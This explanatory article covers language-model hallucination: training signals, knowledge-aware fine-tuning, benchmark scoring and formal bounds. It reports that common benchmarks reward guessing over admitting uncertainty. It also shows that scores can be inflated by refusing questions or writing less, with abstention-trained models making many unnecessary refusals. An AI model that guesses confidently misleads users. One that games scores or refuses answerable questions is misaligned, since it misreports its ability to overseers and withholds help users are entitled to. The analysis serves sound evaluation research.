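# Reducing Hallucination in Language Models Through Knowledge-Aware Training Signals

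## What counts as hallucination, and how training signals reach a model

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with extra training in answering questions, and they answer fluently whether or not they have the facts. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination when it is false or has no support in the material the model is working from. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

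Knowledge-aware training tries to prevent such answers by making the training depend on what the model already knows or on what someone can check. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it reliably produces the fact from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without looking anything up. These facts are its parametric knowledge, and its knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer reliably this way from those it can't.

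### False, unsupported or declined

In work on machine translation around 2019, "hallucination" meant a translation that was disconnected from the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Researchers on summarisation then applied the word to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document ("closed-book"), the word increasingly came to mean a false claim about the world.

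The same sentence can be a hallucination under one meaning but not the other. Suppose a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues note that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on open question answering might accept it as true. They propose that every study name its source of truth and its rule for settling conflicts between sources. For a summary of an earnings report, the source of truth is the report, so writing that the company "exceeded" forecasts is a hallucination if the report shows it missed them. For a closed-book question about who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the source of truth is the world, so "Haruki Murakami" is a hallucination because Jon Fosse won.

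*HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), uses a third standard, the model's own training data. If that data ends in September 2023 and the model names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination under this definition. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model is asked where they took place according to that document, answering "Paris" is a hallucination. The definition is a sensible way to separate outdated answers from made-up ones, but it is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore use Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it, and questions about things that do not exist.

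Researchers also use the labels inconsistently. "Extrinsic" hallucination originally meant a claim that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. In *HalluLens* it means a claim inconsistent with the training data, and Kalai and colleagues extend it to contradictions of external reality. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), drops the intrinsic/extrinsic pair and instead distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which are judged against the world, from faithfulness hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. Knowledge-aware training mostly concerns the closed-book case, where the test is whether a claim is true of the world.

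An abstention, such as "I don't know", is neither false nor unsupported. For a question about someone's birthday, Kalai and colleagues count both the right date and "I don't know" as valid responses, and the other 364 dates as wrong. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining prevents hallucinated content without adding factual knowledge. So when a study reports fewer hallucinations, the model may be right more often, or it may be declining more questions, including some it could have answered. In long answers, it may be making fewer claims. Benchmarks differ in how they score these outcomes, and readers can seldom tell from the headline figure alone which one occurred.

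### Four stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. At each position in a huge body of writing, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training penalises it according to the probability it gave to the token that did. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A probability of 0.9 for the actual token adds about 0.1 to the loss (with natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?"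 with "What is the capital of Germany?"

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into something that answers. People, or other models, write example questions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. The number of examples has grown from roughly ten thousand for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 to about a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe of 2024. As Lambert explains, the loss is the same one as in pre-training, except that the developers mask out the question so that the model learns only to produce the reply. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a paper about a research agent, writes the mask into the formula:

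$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The factor $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the reply and 0 for all others.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to score each answer. If two answers score $r$ and $r'$, the probability that people prefer the first is $e^r/(e^r+e^{r'})$, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes fitting this probability with a cross-entropy loss as well. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarises a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Lambert stresses that, unlike in SFT, the update applies to the response as a whole and the model gets examples of what to avoid.

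In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score might come from a reward model trained on preferences or from a fixed rule that checks the answer. RL is mathematically close to imitation. In the simplest version, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists*, the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) is the same as for cross-entropy, with each sampled response weighted by its reward. The main difference is that SFT penalises a model for departing from somebody else's answer, while RL can penalise it for its own bad guess.

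Developers no longer run each of these stages just once, in order. DeepSeek's R1 went through fine-tuning and RL twice, and several of the newest recipes Lambert describes train a set of specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. This makes it difficult to attribute a released model's hallucinations to any single stage.

### A birth year the model has never seen

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about the birth year of John Estes, who did not appear in the model's pre-training data, to show how ordinary SFT can go wrong. A variant with some invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the question is when a certain violinist was born, and the target answer is "She was born in 1987."

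The opening words add little to the loss, because many answers to such a question begin that way. Most of the loss comes from the year (treated here as one token, though some models split it). If the violinist is famous, the model may already give "1987" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. If she wasn't in the training data, the model may spread its probability evenly over eighty plausible years, which gives "1987" a probability of 0.0125 and a loss of 4.4.

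The same formula produces both figures, and it has no term for whether the model had any grounds for the year. Raising the probability of "1987" from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 1.39 for both the famous violinist and the obscure one, and in both cases the loss is lowest when the model states the year with complete confidence. The push on the target token's score is proportional to one minus its current probability, so it is about ten times as strong for the obscure violinist (0.99 against 0.1). Training also discourages "I don't know", because any probability the model assigns to starting its reply with "I" is unavailable for "She", which raises the loss.

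Training can reduce that loss in two ways. The model can memorise this violinist's birth year, which Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, considers harmless but not very useful. Or it can learn to answer any question about a birth year with a likely one, a habit that works across the whole training set. The model's probabilities may still reflect its uncertainty, spread over eighty years, but its reply states a single year without qualification. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a 2021 essay by Leo Gao, describes the general case, in which a model that imitates someone better informed has to guess the missing information and then acts as confidently as if it had seen it.

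John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an early public presentation of this argument in the talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023. The university's recording is titled *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* (Berkeley Talks). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman pictured the model as containing a web of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off it. If a model has the fact that Star Wars is sci-fi, training it to answer "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi" teaches it to output facts it has. But if "Solo" is missing from the web, training the model to name the Han Solo spin-off film teaches it to guess, even though the target answer is correct. Schulman also predicted that small models trained to imitate ChatGPT's output would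 hallucinate more, because they have fewer facts to draw on. Goldberg added that such a model may also learn to decline questions it could answer, because ChatGPT had declined them.

Both of them raise the practical difficulty that the people writing the example answers do not know what the model has learned. Schulman proposed using SFT to teach a model how to express doubt and RL to teach it when to do so.

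At the time, Schulman's claim was a conjecture with a plausible mechanism but little measurement to support it. Readers commenting under Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights might just teach it the new fact, as pre-training does. One of them also noted that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the SFT models hallucinated less than those further trained with RL. The first objection is more serious, because the InstructGPT results compare stages of training, while Schulman's claim is about known and unknown facts within one stage. Testing that claim took controlled experiments.

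### Where knowledge can enter

Developers who suspect that the model has learned nothing about the violinist can change the training signal at several points. The most direct way is to edit the target text, which leaves the loss function unchanged. They can replace "She was born in 1987" with "I don't know when she was born" or, in a longer biography, leave the sentence out.

They can also keep the target and change its weight. The mask $m_t$ in the SFT formula is a weight on each token, and it doesn't have to be 0 or 1. Setting it near zero for "1987" alone lets the model learn the phrasing of the answer with little pressure to produce the year. Setting it to zero for every token discards the example.

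In preference training, what the model knows determines which of two answers is chosen. An abstention can be chosen over "She was born in 1991" when the model doesn't know the person, and the right year can be chosen over an unnecessary "I don't know" when it does. In RL, the reward reflects what the model knows. Goldberg suggested very high scores for correct answers, medium-low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors, but warned that the balance is not easy to get right. RL also can't reward abstentions if the model never abstains, so some SFT on "I don't know" answers may have to come first.

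Each of these interventions requires a judgement about what the model knows or whether its answer is right. That judgement can come from the model's own repeated answers or from an external reference, such as an encyclopaedia or a database. If the model gives a scatter of different years when asked the same question twenty times, that is good evidence that it is guessing, as with the three birthdays it produced for Kalai. This method needs no answer key, but it misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time. A reference catches that error, but on its own it can't show whether the model already knew the correct answer. The training example that taught the model to guess gave the correct year, 1987. Combining the two sources gives a usable definition of an unknown fact as one that the model never produces correctly when asked repeatedly before the training in question.

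The phrase "knowledge-aware training" has an older meaning that has little to do with the knowledge boundary. In *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?*, Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) use it to mean putting facts from structured databases into a model's training. They treat retrieval as a separate category because it happens when the user asks the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds relevant documents at that moment and adds them to the model's input. A page about the violinist can then supply the year 1987 to a model whose weights never contained it.

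## How benchmarks count correct answers, errors and refusals

Researchers judge these interventions mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for grading the replies. In most benchmarks, an abstention is called a "refusal".

### Short questions with one right answer

TruthfulQA, from 2021, has 817 questions about popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat because people often write them down. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) list it among the older benchmarks that modern models have saturated, meaning that scores no longer distinguish the best models. TruthfulQA is also a poor guide to whether a model respects its knowledge boundary. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one small model on several versions of the same training answers. Across these versions, its TruthfulQA score stayed between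 52% and 56%, while the share of supported claims in the biographies it wrote ranged from 34% to 56%.

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 as a harder test. Hired trainers wrote its 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that would not change over time (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two matched. To keep the set difficult, trainers also checked four replies to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one reply was wrong.

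A ChatGPT model then grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, but a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges it. The headline figure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers as a share of all questions, and correct answers as a share of the questions attempted. For $n$ questions with $c$ correct and $i$ incorrect answers, it simplifies to:

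$$F = \frac{2c}{n + c + i}$$

Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai, who co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with pointing out a loophole in the F-score. A model that scores below 50% always gains by guessing when it is at least 50% sure. The threshold is actually lower than that. If an extra attempt has probability $q$ of being right, it adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, $2q$ to the numerator, so it raises the score whenever $q$ is greater than $F/2$, where $F$ is the current score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess with a better than one-in-five chance of being right.

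Models with nearly the same F-score can also differ greatly in how often they are wrong. Haas and colleagues report an F-score of 28.3 for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Opus attempted about a third of the questions, while Flash attempted nearly all of them. Opus answered 16% of the full set incorrectly, compared with 69% for Flash.

Those results come from SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers selected from OpenAI's SimpleQA. They found that 119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and that nearly a third of all answers were dates. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed. They also removed 30% of the questions remaining at that point because the source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content.

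Both teams selected questions that particular models had failed, which can put those models and their relatives at a disadvantage. Where Haas and colleagues had a choice, they kept questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Between the old set and the new one, GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points and Claude Opus 4's by 4.0, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. The selection probably explains part of these changes, although the clean-up also changed the mix of questions.

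A model may answer an obscure question wrongly because the fact was missing from its training data or because it failed to recall the fact. FACTS Parametric, another Google test, is designed to make the first explanation less likely. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the test's questions reflect what many users want to know, and Wikipedia has to support every answer, so the fact was probably in the model's pre-training data.

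### Three models under AA-Omniscience's formulas

The AA-Omniscience benchmark penalises wrong answers directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025, and *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes the method. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without documents or tools, and are told beforehand that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

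A grading model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not-attempted replies, the metrics are:

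$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Omniscience hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. The three headline metrics do not include the more familiar error rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions), but readers can calculate it by subtracting the net score from the accuracy in percent.

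The Omniscience hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a rate of 100%, because the denominator is just the one question it missed. A model can also have a low rate when most of its answers are wrong. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions.

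Three hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions, show how much a comparison of models depends on the metric. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Model C declines all 100.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Error rate | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 100% (40 of 40) | 20% (10 of 50) | 0% (0 of 100) |
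| Net score | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| SimpleQA F-score | 60 | 62.5 | 0 |

A has the best accuracy, B has the best net score, and C has the lowest error rate and hallucination rate. Suppose A and B are the same model before and after some new training. Its hallucination rate has fallen from 100% to 20%, but it knows no more than before, and it gives ten fewer correct answers as well as thirty fewer wrong ones. If the training had instead taught it thirty more of the facts, it would have given 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Its error rate would have fallen by the same amount, to 10%, but its Omniscience hallucination rate would still be 100%.

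The net score's ranking depends on the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues had suggested a general version in which a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $k$ points, where the user chooses $k$. A then scores $60 - 40k$, B scores $50 - 10k$ and C scores 0. A comes first if $k$ is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 5, and C if it is above 5. AA-Omniscience sets $k$ to 1. Wei and colleagues' own example is 9, which gives a positive score only to a model that gets more than 90% of its attempted answers right. With that penalty, A scores −300 and B scores −40, so both do worse than a model that never answers. A penalty of 9 might suit questions about drug doses, but it would be a strange choice for trivia.

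Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested, because only three scored above zero. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%, but a developer could train a model to decline nearly all of them. They suggest that a future version might halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answers everything and is right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0.

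Artificial Analysis also uses AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, but scores it differently there. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Under that formula, A would earn 6 index points, B would earn 9, and C, which declines every question, would earn 5.

### Why v1 and v1.1 scores do not compare

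On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revised benchmark, AA-Omniscience v1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published with the first version, added new ones and corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong. The grader is now OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas the original paper used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Net scores fell by 2 points on average but by a median of only 0.6, so some models' scores must have fallen much further than most.

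Artificial Analysis states that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and small average changes do not alter that. Removing easy questions lowers a model's score even if the model is the same. If the company deleted 20 questions that Model B had answered correctly, B's accuracy would drop from 50% to 37.5% and its net score from 40 to 25. Its hallucination rate would stay at 20% because that calculation excludes correct answers, though new questions and a new grader can change that rate too. A before-and-after comparison of a training method therefore has to use the same version for both measurements.

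### Long answers, one claim at a time

FActScore, from 2023, grades each claim in an answer separately, because a long answer such as a biography can mix true and invented facts. A model splits the answer into atomic claims, a search step finds evidence for each claim, and a model then judges whether the evidence supports it. The score is the percentage of claims that are supported. In its best-known test, models write biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, and each person's page is the only evidence.

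WildHallucinations covers a wider range of subjects, including computing, finance, culture and geography. About half of its entities have no Wikipedia page, so Becker and colleagues' version uses evidence from Google Search. VeriScore changes the first step, splitting an answer into claims, and is designed to extract only claims that can be verified. FActScore's splitter was built around biographies, and on more general answers it often produces claims that nobody could check, such as one about an unidentified "he" or a comment on the answer itself.

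All these scores measure the share of claims that are supported, so a model can raise its score by saying less. A biography containing only "She was a violinist" can score 100%. A refusal contains no claims, so researchers have to decide how to score it. Becker and colleagues' version of FActScore counts it as fully supported.

Suppose the three models from the earlier example are each asked for 100 biographies, and every biography they write contains 30 claims. Model A writes all 100, with 18 supported claims in each. Model B writes 60, with 25 supported claims in each, and declines the other 40. Model C declines all 100.

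| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 1,800 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Unsupported claims | 1,200 | 300 | 0 |
| Score if refusals are left out | 60% | 83% | undefined |
| Score if refusals count as fully supported | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Score if refusals count as zero | 60% | 50% | 0% |

Model C gets a perfect score for writing nothing, which even the net score would not have given it.

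Giving refusals full marks affects published results. Becker and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that first removes from the training answers any claim the base model cannot reliably recall. On 500 biographies, the FActScore rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but refusals rose from 4 to 252. In the biographies that the models did write, the share of claims that were supported rose from 36% to 56%, so about half of the 42-point gain came from the marks given to refusals. The remaining 20 points don't cleanly measure improvement either, because the model trained on filtered answers mostly declined to write about people the other model had hallucinated about, which left it with an easier set.

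The raw counts are more informative. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, based on the published percentages. Many users would accept that trade, but it is not the same as more than doubling a model's factual accuracy. Becker and colleagues also attribute the higher score to a more conservative policy about when to answer.

### Questions a model ought to decline

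Some benchmarks test refusals directly by mixing answerable questions with ones that have no answer. UnknownBench has three parts, each with more than 4,000 questions. The unanswerable questions in FalseQA have false premises, those in NEC are about invented concepts, and those in RefuNQ are real questions with random nouns replaced by things that do not exist. Researchers report recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and precision, the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions.

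Becker and colleagues balanced each part so that half the questions had answers. On RefuNQ, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method that removes unrecalled claims raised refusal recall from 51% to 79% and lowered refusal precision from 68% to 63%. Despite the small drop in precision, unnecessary refusals nearly doubled, from 24 to about 47 per 100 answerable questions. Overall accuracy rose by less than three points.

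The usual summary figure, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and on a balanced set it overrates a model that declines every question. Such a model has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 66.7. That is higher than ordinary fine-tuning scores on both RefuNQ (58.0) and NEC (56.4), and only two or three points below the best method in the comparison. Accuracy is a better check for this problem, since a model that declines everything scores exactly 50%.

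Invented concepts are also a narrow test. A model may learn to recognize made-up words and still invent a birth year for a real but obscure violinist. AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of 20 datasets, is broader. It includes questions that leave out necessary details, rest on outdated information or ask about things that nobody knows. However, most of its questions are unanswerable for any model, so they don't test for the gaps in knowledge that differ from one model to the next.

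### Answers checked against a supplied document

When a model has a document to work from, a grader can check the answer against that document alone. HHEM, a small classifier from the search company Vectara, estimates whether a source text supports a summary of it. A model can reliably score well by copying sentences from the source word for word. Google's FACTS Grounding gives models long documents with a request about each one. Its judge models first disqualify answers that do not properly address the request, even if the document supports them. They then check whether the document supports the remaining answers. This keeps models from earning credit with short, evasive answers.

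Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, ties the two requirements together more closely. A model reads a set of case documents and writes memos or similar work. One judge model lists statements that contradict the documents, misattribute content to them or have no basis in them. A second judge reviews the list and removes weak findings. A single material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero, and so does abandoning the task. However, a separate figure, the average number of hallucinations per task, excludes abandoned tasks, so a model could lower its average by giving up on difficult cases. The check also ignores citations to case law, so it could miss an invented precedent.

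High scores on these tests show that a model can stick to a text, but they reveal little about its closed-book answers.

### Grading errors, leaked questions and saturation

Nearly all these benchmarks use one model to grade another. Wei and colleagues read 300 of SimpleQA's graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two, though they did not formally study its accuracy. In another check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Fifteen of those were right, and another 28 revealed faults in the questions themselves, such as conflicting sources or more than one correct answer. Wei and colleagues estimate from this that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. That is tolerable while models score around 40%, but it would obscure the differences between models scoring 95%.

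Haas and colleagues looked for unreliable grading in SimpleQA by having its grader mark each reply ten times and examining the replies whose grades varied. One problem was that the grader required numbers to match to the last significant figure, so it marked a model wrong for saying that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019 when the reference answer was 8,282. After they added an acceptable range to each numerical answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, a change at least as large as some published differences between training methods.

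The grader also classified soft refusals inconsistently. When asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the show gives no exact number (the reference answer is seven). A grader could mark this reply as incorrect or not attempted. Such cases matter for knowledge-aware training because it tends to produce more hedged replies. Under the revised instructions, a reply that lists several possible answers without choosing one counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by naming every candidate.

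AA-Omniscience's original grading instructions have similar flaws. They require numbers to match to the last significant figure, but one of their examples accepts 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. Another marks "1.5" as incorrect when the reference is version "1.5.0", although an accurate answer with too little detail should count as partially correct, which carries no penalty. Jackson and colleagues chose their grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did, but they did not state how often it agreed. They also found that net scores barely changed across ten repeated runs, which rules out much random noise but not mistakes that the grader makes every time.

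For long answers, errors can enter at each of the three steps. A badly split claim may be impossible to check, and a search may miss the evidence for a true claim. Becker and colleagues exclude claims that their verifier labels "not known", so an invented detail that no source mentions may be left out of the count instead of lowering the score.

Contamination is another concern, because a model trained on the test questions may remember the answers. SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, while Artificial Analysis publishes only a sample of its questions and keeps the rest private. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the public and private questions across 86 models, with public scores 0.2 points lower on average. This shows that the public sample, which the company chose to match the private set, is representative. It isn't a test for leakage,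 because the company made the comparison at launch, before developers could have trained on the new sample. If models' public scores later rose above their private scores, that would be evidence of leakage.

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, even if the questions never leak. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA because models had saturated TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two earlier sets of factual questions. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, the highest net score was 4.8. Within about a year the leading model had reached 67, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions by then.

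## Why training rewards guessing, and whether models can tell what they know

A language model can learn to state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will get comparisons such as 572 < 120,523 wrong.

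### Facts that appear once

The proof uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised. In a random sample, the share of items that have appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see more new species.

Suppose a model trains on a million documents, each reporting one person's lunch. Some 200,000 lunches appear in only one document each, and another 100,000 appear in eight documents each. Since 20% of the documents report a lunch that appears only once, about a fifth of future documents will report a lunch that is not in the training data.

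A calibrated model has to put about 20% of its probability on those unseen lunches. Calibration here means that if the model gives a group of claims the same probability, those claims appear in real text with that probability on average. Unseen lunches make up a fifth of new text, so a model that gave every one of them a probability of zero would fail this test. The model can't tell which unseen lunches happened, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to lunches that never happened.

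With probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents. If the model is perfectly calibrated and there are 300,000 possible false lunches for each true one, the last two terms are 0.001 and 0.007. The model then invents a lunch at least 19.2% of the time.

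The model could still memorise all 200,000 of the once-seen lunches, since the theorem uses their share only to estimate how much the model has not seen. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the theorem does not explain them. Article titles usually appear many times, on CVs, publishers' pages and indexes, so the bound for them is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

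The setting is also highly simplified. Each document contains at most one claim, every claim is true, the world never changes, and the model writes without a prompt. The most important assumption, regularity, is that after training, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true and equally common on average. This assumption fails if even one person eats the same lunch every day. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the second half of the assumption, the error term grows with the number of documents until the bound rules nothing out. In the lunch example, the term would grow from 0.001 to 1,000.

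### From judging statements to generating them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to chatbots, which answer questions and can decline to answer. The current version of their paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The main step in their argument is to show that generating valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a given text is valid.

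They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The language model can take this test without further training. It marks a statement as valid if its own probability of producing that statement is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The theorem then says:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

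The left side is the probability that the model generates an error. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration that compares the share of the model's output above the cut-off with the share of real text above it.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test, which gives each false statement a weight of $1/(2|E|)$. A model that wrongly marks one as valid generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice that weight. The model can also misjudge valid statements by giving them too little probability. A calibrated model produces low-probability text about as often as such text occurs in the training distribution. Valid statements, at less than $1/|E|$ each, are too few to account for all of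 that output, so most of it consists of errors.

A birthday question has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so the middle term, the ratio of valid responses to errors, is about 0.5%. If a model misjudges 10% of the test items and has a $\delta$ of 1%, it must generate errors at least 18% of the time.

Pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model put too much or too little probability above the cut-off, rescaling that probability would lower the cross-entropy loss, so a model flexible enough to rescale it will learn to do so.

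A further theorem recovers the result about once-seen facts, this time with questions and abstentions included:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question is answered exactly once, and $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. Kalai and colleagues summarise the bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That holds only for very large training sets. With a million examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of only 7.7%, and reaching 18% takes about a hundred million examples. They also show that an efficient algorithm can be calibrated and have an error rate no higher than roughly $\text{sr}$, so the bound can't be raised much.

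The theorem's bound holds even when the training data contains many "I don't know" replies, so adding such replies to the pre-training text is not enough by itself.

Other errors occur because a model represents the task badly. Older "trigram" models predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of". If the two cases are equally common, any trigram model is wrong on these sentences at least half the time, no matter how much text it is trained on.

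Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never errs, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. The theorems apply to any model, but they imply errors only for one that stays calibrated, and developers can give up calibration after pre-training.

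### Grading and the confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the guessing that persists after later training. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by such scores, so their choices can preserve guessing even if nobody wants it.

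Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect to score:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. At 70% confidence, answering has an expected score of $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so it should answer. The 2025 paper mistakenly lists the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, which would make answering the better choice at 70%. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to $t = 0$ and AA-Omniscience's net score to $t = 0.5$.

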